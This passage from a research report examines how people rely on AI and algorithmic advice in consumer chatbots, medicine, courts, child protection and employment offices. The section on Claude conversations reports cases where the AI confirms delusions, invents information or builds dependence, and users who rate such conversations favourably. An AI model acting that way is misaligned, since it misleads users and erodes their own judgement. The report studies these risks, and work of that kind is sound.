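In the model, a person either follows the advice or ignores it, but real people often use advice to form their own plan. A driver whose navigation software recommends an unexpected turn might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. A loan officer might see a poor risk score and ring the applicant's employer. The model leaves out both responses, although in each case the person uses the advice without giving up control.

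Oberman also leaves out skill loss, assuming that people remain as capable on their own as they were at the start. If their abilities decline as Bainbridge expected, they suffer a further loss that neither a cap nor a reset would prevent. This can happen even when no adviser has an interest in causing it.

Reliance in the model also depends on the kind of message, not the quality of the advice, so a disastrous recommendation does nothing to reduce it. Real people often lose trust after a visible mistake. Oberman chose this as a worst case. His results show what could follow from his assumptions, and he does not test the equation on actual users.

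The model describes one person and one adviser, so applying it to an institution is an analogy. A bank has many employees, who come and go, and managers who can change the rules. Oberman limits his guarantees to individual relationships. He also points out that the people who enforce an institution's cap may use AI advice themselves, so the cap may not be independent of that advice.

### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

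*Who's in Charge?*, a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's AI system, Claude, from one week in December 2025. It treats people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions go against their values. The researchers could rarely observe this directly, so they mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to cause it.

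| Potential harm | What a severe case looks like | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | About 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | About 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | About 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

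The moderate rating for actions is closest to this report's definition of delegation. It covers users who regularly hand over significant decisions and repeatedly ask what they should do. It applies to about 1 in 113 conversations, making it much more common than any of the severe ratings.

Researchers studying conversations with Claude looked for conditions that might make harm more likely. In about 1 in 2,500 conversations, they found severe reliance, in which users could not get through the day without Claude. In about 1 in 3,900, users treated it as a supreme authority. Rates of potential harm rose with the severity of these conditions.

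Signs of actual harm were also rare. About 0.048% of conversations contained evidence that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and 0.018% that a user had acted against their own values. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted to partners or relatives and immediately regretted it. The true rates could be higher, because people who regret a decision may never return to tell the chatbot. The researchers calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort a user's beliefs.

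Another Claude model rated the conversations. In a validation test, more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels, and a rating of "none" counts as close to "mild". The researchers warn against treating their figures as precise.

Most users asked for verdicts and scripts, and usually accepted them with little resistance. Among conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received more favourable ratings than average. Ratings fell below average where users appeared to have acted against their values, but stayed above average where they had adopted false beliefs.

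These ratings bear on Oberman's assumption that an adviser loses some approval at first by building dependence. If users like dependence-building messages immediately, the adviser may have no lost approval to recover, and even a very short session would not remove the incentive to send them. But the ratings cover whole conversations, so they do not show which messages users liked. The researchers also tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not substantially change the rate of disempowering answers.

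In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not determine why, but the mix of users who give feedback may have changed. They examined each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether any individual was becoming more reliant. Testing Oberman's equation would require following the same people over time.

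The study provides even less evidence about reliance at work. Potential for harm appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development. The study's definitions partly explain the gap. Handing over a technical task does not count as disempowerment, and losing a skill counts only if it affects a person's ability to see clearly or act on their values. If a loan officer asked Claude to assess all 400 of her files, her conversations might therefore receive a rating of "none".

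## Medicine: diagnosis, clinical skill and care decisions

Researchers have run randomised trials on doctors who use AI, so medicine offers more direct evidence of how professionals rely on it than consumer chatbot conversations do. AI has helped doctors find more cancers and, in one recent trial, diagnose written cases more accurately. Wrong advice from AI has also misled doctors, even after training. In most of this research, a doctor still makes the final decision. In Utah, however, software has begun to renew and write prescriptions under agreements that let doctors check fewer of them over time.

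### Wrong advice from a chatbot

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues tested whether doctors trained to use AI would catch its mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, they gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the chatbot, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

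Three physicians scored the answers without knowing who had received which advice. The group given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and the group given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% in the second group.

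The average covers all six cases, including the three without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. Part of that gap may arise because physicians who received a planted error also missed a suggestion that might have been useful. No group worked without ChatGPT, so the trial cannot separate this missed help from the effect of the errors themselves. The trial also had no untrained group, so it shows that the course did not fully protect these physicians, but not whether it helped them.

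Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that any wrong information has this effect, whether it comes from a person or a machine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that supports them. Researchers gave doctors the same incorrect advice but attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert, and accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. "Automation bias" may therefore be the wrong name for what happened in Pakistan. Institutions still have a reason to worry about AI errors in particular, because a fault in a widely used model can mislead doctors in many hospitals at once, whereas a mistaken consultant misleads the colleagues who ask her.

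Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June. This time 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and everyone faced planted errors in three of them. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also received a behavioural nudge, meaning a cue that steers people without restricting their choices. The nudge had two parts:

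- a statement of how accurate ChatGPT had been on benchmark tests, to give the physicians realistic expectations
- an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each case, which the researchers derived by averaging the output of three AI models from different families.

Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the nudge worked in this trial, but the true benefit could be small. These physicians were still relying on AI, because the case-by-case warnings came from other models. If those models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, a reassuring colour would give the doctor another reason to accept it. This may happen more often with natural errors than with errors that researchers plant, because models trained in similar ways may get the same things wrong.

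### Radiologists and misleading prompts

An experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023 found much larger effects, using AI software that did not exist. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, each with a suggested rating on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed that a newly developed AI system had produced the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which established the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

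| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop would probably be smaller in a real clinic, because systems in clinical use are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and because no patient's care depended on these readings. The experiment is stronger evidence that radiologists at every level of experience can be misled than it is of how often this happens.

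A missing prompt can mislead readers too. In a study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. The typical reader found 71% of the cancers that the AI missed when working alone, but only 39% with the AI. Such errors of omission would be hard to notice in practice, because neither the software nor the reader would have marked anything to look at again. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong, so these percentages don't apply to routine screening either.

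Experience offered more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for bulging arteries on brain scans. When the AI raised false alarms, the share of scans rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63.3% among very experienced ones. Each figure is based on only 30 readings. Still, if experienced readers are better at resisting false alarms, a hospital that trains fewer radiologists because it expects AI to do the work will have fewer people able to correct the AI.

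### Trials in which AI improved care

The strongest evidence in favour of AI comes from breast screening in Sweden. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women either to AI-supported reading or to standard double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram. Sánchez reports the final results:

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
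| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that surfaced between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers, which surface between screenings, help show whether a programme that finds more tumours is catching dangerous ones. If the extra tumours were all harmless, interval cancers would be at least as common as before. The difference in interval cancers was small enough to be chance, but the result met the trial's test for being no worse than standard reading. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

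AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. This may be the main attraction for a service short of radiologists, but it could also leave the service less able to return to double reading. A programme that cut its staff in line with the workload would need about 79% more reading time to do so. One that kept its radiologists and gave them other work could switch back much sooner.

AI has also improved detection in colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. The main measure of quality is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In a trial with 685 patients, software that marks possible growths on the screen raised this rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. In another, with 1,058 patients, it rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. Most of the extra adenomas in the first trial were small, and neither trial followed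 patients to see whether fewer developed cancer.

Evidence on diagnosing a patient from a written history is more mixed. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians scored 76% with access to the AI model GPT-4 and 74% without it, with no clear difference between the two. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that doctors benefit most when they can easily check the AI's output, though nobody has tested this explanation directly. An endoscopist can look at the spot the AI has marked on the screen, but a physician checking a suggested diagnosis has to do much of the reasoning again.

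A later trial found that AI can improve this kind of reasoning, although Sánchez concludes from the Goh trial that it has not. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested 70 clinicians on the same written cases, with the same scoring scheme. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case independently, compare its answer with the clinician's and point out where the two disagreed. Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who gave their own answer first scored 75% with ordinary resources and 82% after the comparison. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from either group.

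The order of work affected the AI's answers too. All three of the clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent analysis in 48% of sampled cases when the clinician went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A hospital that makes doctors commit to an answer before they see the AI's may therefore protect their judgement but weaken the second opinion. Clinicians who went first then consulted the AI, and their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

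The evidence of benefit comes from larger and better-designed studies than the evidence of harm. Sánchez warns against taking much comfort from this, because researchers usually design trials to detect benefits and rarely make them large enough to detect harms.

### Skill loss among endoscopists

In a 2025 study of four endoscopy centres in Poland, Budzyń and colleagues looked for the kind of skill loss that Bainbridge had predicted. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after, when the same doctors used AI for only some patients. The doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 procedures) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

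In this observational study, the researchers did not randomly assign endoscopists or patients to AI. The patients who had colonoscopies without AI might have differed between the two periods, or detection might have fallen for an unrelated reason, such as the season or a busier schedule. The researchers adjusted for several differences and still found a decline, but could adjust only for what they had measured. Six months is also too short to show whether any loss lasts.

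Sánchez's search found no other direct evidence on skill loss, but it missed a Norwegian trial from June 2026. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured how often each endoscopist found at least one growth of 5 mm or more:

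| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced group's improvement while using AI was statistically significant. Neither group's performance changed significantly between the first phase and the last, so the endoscopists had neither lost skill nor learned from the software.

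Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies measured different things. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other patients when they worked without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Doctors' skill might decline while they use AI and recover after they stop. If so, a hospital whose system suddenly failed would face the decline, because its doctors would have been using the software until then.

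The experienced Norwegians may also have kept their skill after the AI was removed because they had barely relied on it. It did not help them find more growths, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it effectively. The inexperienced group did rely on the AI, but they gained experience throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

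Pedersen and colleagues discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection rates without AI did not decline after a hospital introduced it. The experience doctors gained over those three years could have hidden a loss of skill there too. Nobody has yet replicated the Polish result. The evidence so far is compatible with a temporary loss of skill among doctors who use AI every day, but does not establish a permanent one.

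### Software that decides about care

A few medical systems already decide without a doctor's approval. One screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, a disease that damages the eye. In a trial with 900 people, it detected 87.2% of cases and cleared 90.7% of people without the disease. No specialist checked the images at the point of care. The task is narrow and the software's accuracy is easy to measure.

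Software can also shape care by choosing which patients come to a doctor's attention. Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial program that selected patients for extra help and used past spending on patients to estimate how ill they were. Because less is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the program selected too few Black patients. In a simulation, replacing cost with a direct measure of illness raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. A doctor could hardly correct this by overriding the program, because she would not see the patients it had left out.

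Utah has gone furthest in handing prescriptions over to AI. State law lets its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy temporarily suspend rules for selected companies, an arrangement called a regulatory sandbox. Doctronic was the first company to use the sandbox for prescriptions, and its chatbot renews them for about 190 drugs, mostly for long-term conditions. According to the commentary *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company kept to a contract with safety and privacy terms.

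A patient confirms their identity and answers questions about their health, and the software checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or transfers the patient to one of Doctronic's doctors. The list of drugs it can renew excludes injectable drugs and medicines for pain and attention disorders, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Each renewal costs $4. This could be a real improvement for someone who would otherwise run out of blood-pressure tablets while waiting for an appointment.

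Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes three phases. Doctors first review every renewal, then 10% of cases, then a random sample. Seven months after the launch, the programme was still in its first phase. Utah has released these results from the first five months:

- The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations.
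- When the reviewing doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two accepted the renewal 97% of the time.
- The software declined to renew in the other 28% of cases. Doctors thought it had been too cautious in 31% of these.

Out of 100 requests, the first doctor would question six or seven of the 72 renewals, and both doctors would reject about two. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, the sample was small, and the review did not compare these results with how often two doctors disagree about a colleague's renewals. Utah has started an independent review. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz has said the company can adjust the software to approve more requests.

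Before the launch, Doctronic's evidence came from its own study of 500 telehealth consultations, which tested diagnosis and treatment plans. In the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, said Utah should have demanded data on prescription renewals first.

In October 2026 Utah also let software start new prescriptions. An app from the company Nolla Health scans a patient's face, scores their acne and chooses among eight creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that doctors will check less as the pilot grows. A doctor must approve each prescription in advance for the first 100 patients. The software will then prescribe for another 400 by itself, with a doctor reviewing its decisions weekly. After that, a doctor will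 check at least 10% of its decisions once a month. Every prescription will carry a clinician's name even though no person wrote it, which clearly separates formal from effective authority.

Monthly checks can find a recurring fault but protect few individual patients. Suppose the app writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and five contain a serious error. A 10% sample has about a 41% chance of including at least one of the five. Over three months, with 15 errors, the chance rises to about 79%. The doctor still has to recognise the error, and nine in ten prescriptions are never checked. That may be acceptable for acne creams, whose likely side effects are redness and peeling, but Doctronic's list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops internal bleeding.

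### Who can reverse a prescription

A doctor who approves each prescription in advance can stop it, but one who reviews it afterwards can only correct it, and the patient may already have taken the drug. A patient's regular doctor is even less involved in the decision. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes another newly approved service, August AI, which will let patients renew prescriptions without contacting the original prescriber. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether Doctronic's software should need access to the health record kept by the patient's in-person doctor. Without that record, the software depends on the patient to mention anything that has changed.

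Utah's medical licensing board normally decides who may practise medicine there, but its members learned about Doctronic from the news. In spring 2026, eleven of them wrote to the state asking it to halt the programme. Alan Smith, who heads the board, told the Associated Press that the state in effect replied that they had no say. Five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversaw the programme at the time. The state kept it running, but dropped two drugs from the list and set up a joint working group with the board. Nolla met the board before receiving approval, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee its prescription reviews. The board's protest seems to have won doctors a larger role in Nolla's programme than they had in Doctronic's.

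State officials can still reverse course, because the agreements are temporary and August AI needs written approval before it reduces human oversight. The federal Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, has not authorised any AI chatbot and has signalled that it will largely leave the field alone. Utah is widening its programme. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on.

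Patients can go back to a doctor if Utah ends these programmes, provided that doctors still have time for them. Oskowitz hopes that handing routine work to AI will let each doctor manage thousands more patients. A clinic that reorganised itself this way would still have the right to take the work back but, like the bank that let its loan officers go, would have too few people to do it.

Doctors who keep the final decision face a different pressure, which is legal liability. Sánchez notes that a doctor who follows a wrong recommendation from the software may be liable for the misdiagnosis, while one who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for disregarding information she had. If courts punished doctors more often for rejecting correct recommendations than for following wrong ones, doctors would have reason to approve whatever the software recommended. The law is still unsettled,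 and by September 2026 the body that handles negligence claims for the NHS in England had received its first claims in which AI was a possible factor.

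## Government and courts: what officials do with algorithmic advice

Judges and caseworkers, like doctors, may have to answer for rejecting software's advice if they are wrong. Field studies have found that they often reject it anyway. In one American city, judges released more than half of the defendants whom the software recommended keeping in jail. Child-protection teams in a Colorado county almost never changed a decision to fit a risk score. But software can still influence officials who make the final decision, sometimes in ways its designers did not intend.

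### Judges who override a risk score

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 of these decisions, made by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The law there directed judges to release most defendants and to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or an arrest for a new crime.

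The city's software adds up points for facts such as a defendant's age at first arrest and earlier convictions. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime. If the new-crime score is 6, the software recommends detention. Otherwise it recommends release, often with conditions such as regular check-ins. Judges see the scores and the recommendation, and can depart from the recommendation for any reason.

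Judges detained 12% of the defendants whom the software recommended releasing, and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. Overall, they overrode its recommendations in 18% of cases. Some of these overrides may not have been deliberate, because the study counts a defendant as detained if he could not pay the bail the judge set.

The judges kept effective authority, but the recommendation still influenced them. Release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the cutoff score, where the recommendation switches from release to detention. Defendants just on either side of that score are likely to pose similar risks. If so, about 14 in every 100 people near the cutoff stayed in jail because of where the designers had set it. An override rate therefore doesn't measure all of the software's influence. Part of the judges' authority had passed to whoever chose the cutoff, as the loan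 officer's authority had passed to head office.

### How to compare a judge with an algorithm

To find out whether the overrides helped, Angelova and colleagues had to estimate what would have happened if the judges had followed the software. They could observe misconduct only among released defendants, so they could not know whether those held in jail would have come to court if released.

Judges also differ in leniency, and a strict judge may see less misconduct simply because she releases fewer people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, they compared her results with what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who is more lenient than the algorithm's designers, but ranks defendants by risk exactly as the algorithm does, would get the same results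 as the algorithm.

Suppose that a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and that 20% of those she releases commit misconduct. The 80 defendants with the lowest scores include some whom she jailed, so their behaviour is partly unknown. Other judges' decisions can fill the gap. Cases reach judges more or less at random, so every judge sees a similar mix of people, but some release nearly everyone with a low score. With invented figures, the results for this low-scoring group might look like this:

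| Share of the low-scoring group that a judge releases | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|
| 80% | 14% |
| 90% | 16% |
| 95% | 17% |
| 100% (estimate) | 18% |

The misconduct rate rises by one percentage point for every five-point increase in the release rate. Extending that line to a 100% release rate gives an estimated misconduct rate of 18% for the algorithm, compared with the judge's actual 20%. Her overrides have therefore raised misconduct by two points.

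The last step is the weakest, because it assumes that the trend continues. In the real data many judges released nearly all low-scoring defendants, so little extrapolation was needed, and other ways of extrapolating gave similar results. The method also assumes that judges were trying only to prevent misconduct, as the law required. It would work less well for sentencing, where judges may also weigh punishment and deterrence.

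On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. About 90% did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues report the same split in the version later published in *The Review of Economic Studies*.

### What the better judges did differently

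The more accurate judges overrode the software about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants with similar records. The two groups differed in how they used information the software did not consider. In a survey, the more accurate judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the less accurate judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also treated an out-of-state address as a warning sign, although it predicted little.

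Unrelated cases also affected the less accurate judges. A graph in *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, shows that these judges became stricter with other defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial on an earlier charge. Their release rate fell by as much as 12 percentage points. The more accurate judges did not react this way.

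These findings support an argument for taking release decisions away from most judges. Angelova and colleagues say that automating these decisions could substantially reduce misconduct, although it would also remove the overrides that help. A court might prefer to let only its best judges override the algorithm, but it would struggle to identify them because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise. The better judges were also similar to the others in age, politics and experience, and differed notably only in being less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

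The judges in this city also had little chance to learn anything that was not in the file. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. The prosecutor almost never attended. Human discretion might be worth more in a court where judges question defendants.

### Courts where advice changed little

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research, most of it American, on risk scores in criminal justice. They concluded that the scores have had modest effects at most and found no sign that judges rely on them too much.

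In the first randomised trial in a working court, which covered 1,891 cases, the court followed the software's recommendation 70% of the time. Error rates were about the same as in cases without a recommendation. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, note that the trial evaluated only one judge, so the 70% may reflect one person's habits. It may also overstate the software's influence, since the judge could have made some of the same decisions without it.

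The judge in that court may have been right to override the recommendations. An analysis that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe found that the recommendations would have been less accurate than the judge's unaided decisions, and would have required cash bail from more people who went on to commit no crime. The mid-Atlantic city used different software, so the two results do not conflict, but they show that a court cannot assume its software is better than its judges.

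In 2003 Virginia gave sentencing judges a risk score, partly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. The score affected sentences less as time went on, whereas its influence should have grown if judges were gradually coming to depend on it. When judges departed from the score, they were more lenient towards some offenders according to age, marriage and employment. They also gave Black offenders longer sentences, so keeping human judgement in this case also preserved a racial disparity.

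Most of the scores in these studies come from older statistical methods that combine a few recorded facts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one agency, Pennsylvania's parole board, that used more advanced machine learning. None of these trials tested software that drafts a reasoned decision, and judges who disregard a number might respond differently to it.

Advice can also affect officials' decisions by changing who gets the blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail decisions made with and without an explicit recommendation. Recommendations for leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging to the judge. If a defendant commits a crime after release, the judge can point out that the software recommended releasing him. The recommendation could therefore change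 the judge's decision without changing her view of the risk.

### Risk scores in child protection

Child-protection agencies in the United States receive about four million calls a year and cannot investigate every family. Some agencies now use software that estimates a child's chance of entering foster care within two years and shows staff a score from 1 to 20. Researchers have tested such scores in several counties, with different results.

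Grimon and Mills ran a trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. It included 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports of suspected abuse or neglect. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. They could look up an algorithm's score for a randomly chosen half of the families, and they recorded doing so in at least 73% of those decisions.

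Children whose teams could see the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader measure of harm, based on six kinds of hospital visit, was 0.05 standard deviations lower, which was only just statistically significant. These teams did not investigate more families overall, or investigate children with high scores more often. They seem to have chosen better which families to investigate by combining the score with other information.

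The software calculated the score mainly from a family's past contact with the agency and did not use the new allegation. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved the teams some of the work of piecing together this history, so they could focus more on what had changed. Notes from the meetings support this explanation. The teams also investigated low-scoring Black children less often when they had the score, with no clear increase in harm, but fewer than 4% of the children in the trial were Black.

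Staff in another Colorado county, Douglas, paid much less attention to a similar score. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of meetings that covered 207 referrals, some of which had a score. A high score changed the team's decision in only two cases. In one, the team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker urged the others to reconsider, because the team could not rule out that someone had caused the child's cuts.

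When a score matched the team's view, the caseworkers took it as confirmation and moved on, and the researchers saw nobody question it. Caseworkers found mid-range scores useless because they had to either investigate or not. When a score contradicted them, they usually explained it away by arguing that the software gave too much weight to old reports or a parent's drinking, or that it lacked information about the family's present situation.

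Some of these explanations were reasonable, since the software did ignore the new report. But the caseworkers were often guessing. They had received three hours of training, and some admitted that they had not read the materials or did not know which records the software used. The study took place soon after the county introduced the score, and staff knew that researchers were recording them, so they may have behaved differently than usual.

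*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a third trial, which gave the score to supervisors, who decide which cases need closer scrutiny. The researchers randomised 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors with access to the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and provided more services to this group. Decisions about lower-risk children changed little. The agency later received fewer new reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities had widened.

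| Study | When staff saw the score | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Grimon and Mills | After hearing the allegation, before discussing what to do | Fewer injury admissions, but no more investigations of high-scoring children |
| Eiermann and colleagues | After reaching a first assessment | Two changed decisions |
| Baron and colleagues | Alongside the case records | More foster care and services for the highest-risk children |

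### Why the child-protection results differ

Timing may explain part of the difference. The teams in Grimon and Mills's trial saw the score while they were still forming a view. In Douglas County, the caseworkers had already told one another what they thought, so changing their minds meant admitting doubt in front of colleagues. Order also mattered in Everett and colleagues' trial with clinicians. But no child-protection trial has randomised the timing, and the counties differed in other ways, including how well staff understood the score.

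The studies also measured different things. Eiermann and colleagues counted changed decisions and tested whether investigations followed the scores, while Grimon and Mills measured what happened to the children. A score that helps a team ask better questions could make children safer without making decisions match the score. So the Douglas County transcripts, which cover too few referrals and contain no information on injuries, do not show that the county's score was useless.

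Grimon and Mills could not legally or practically let the software decide alone, but they estimated what would have happened if it had. Their results suggest that the teams with the score did better than the software would have alone, and that forcing teams to investigate every high-scoring child would not have helped. By contrast, most judges in the mid-Atlantic city made outcomes worse when they overrode the software.

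The social workers had a detailed account of the new allegation, which the software lacked, while the judges had only a short report and a hearing of a few minutes. To keep its officials' judgement useful, an agency would have to make sure they still get information the software lacks. Cutting the time for each case could deprive them of that information, even if they kept every formal power to override the software.

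### Avoiding blame in a Swiss employment office

Officials can also change their work in response to a prediction without adopting it as their own view. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) analysed an experiment in public employment offices in the Swiss canton of Fribourg. The software predicted how long each newly registered person would stay unemployed, so that caseworkers could give early help to people at risk of long unemployment. The main data cover 3,183 job seekers and 86 caseworkers between October 2013 and February 2014. Caseworkers saw the prediction for a random half of their clients, after recording their own estimate.

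Caseworkers used the software's predictions of how long clients would be unemployed in the opposite way from what its designers had intended. When the software predicted a short period, caseworkers became more likely to arrange a second meeting within a month. Those clients then found work faster and lowered the wage they were willing to accept, although their later pay was no different. Clients predicted to be unemployed for a long time received no similar increase in attention.

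Arni and Körtner think the predictions made caseworkers easier to blame. The data do not fit well with the alternative explanation that caseworkers simply preferred easy clients. Without a prediction, caseworkers did not give more meetings to people they expected to find work quickly.

Suppose a client is still unemployed after six months. Without a prediction, a supervisor cannot tell whether the case was difficult or the caseworker did too little. If the software predicted 80 days of unemployment, the caseworker looks at fault, but if it predicted 300, nobody will be surprised. Caseworkers can therefore protect themselves by spending their time on clients who were predicted to find work quickly, even if other clients need them more.

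This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not vary what supervisors could see, so it did not test the explanation directly. It would also account for why these caseworkers differed from the judges in Albright's study. A judge has some protection if a defendant commits a crime after the algorithm recommended release. But a prediction that a client will soon find work exposes the caseworker to blame if the client does not find it.

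The predictions were also very poor, explaining less than 1% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, compared with 3.3% for the caseworkers' own estimates. The software had performed much better when its designers tested it on earlier data. Caseworkers changed their beliefs only slightly in response to the predictions, but they did change how they spent their time. An agency that checked only whether staff agreed with the software could have missed that change.

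### Assigning cases by algorithm in Peru

Peru's environmental enforcement agency let software take over from managers in assigning cases to its legal analysts, who prepare penalties against firms that break environmental rules. The analysts have nine months after notifying a firm of the charges, or at most twelve with an extension, before the agency must drop the case. When managers assigned the cases, some analysts often had much more work than others.

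*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) describes a trial in which some analysts received their cases from managers and others from an algorithm. The trial followed 1,405 cases and 95 analysts in the second half of 2023. The algorithm assigned cases based on how complex they were, how close they were to expiring and how much work each analyst could do. It was meant to help the agency complete as many cases as possible and to spread the work more evenly.

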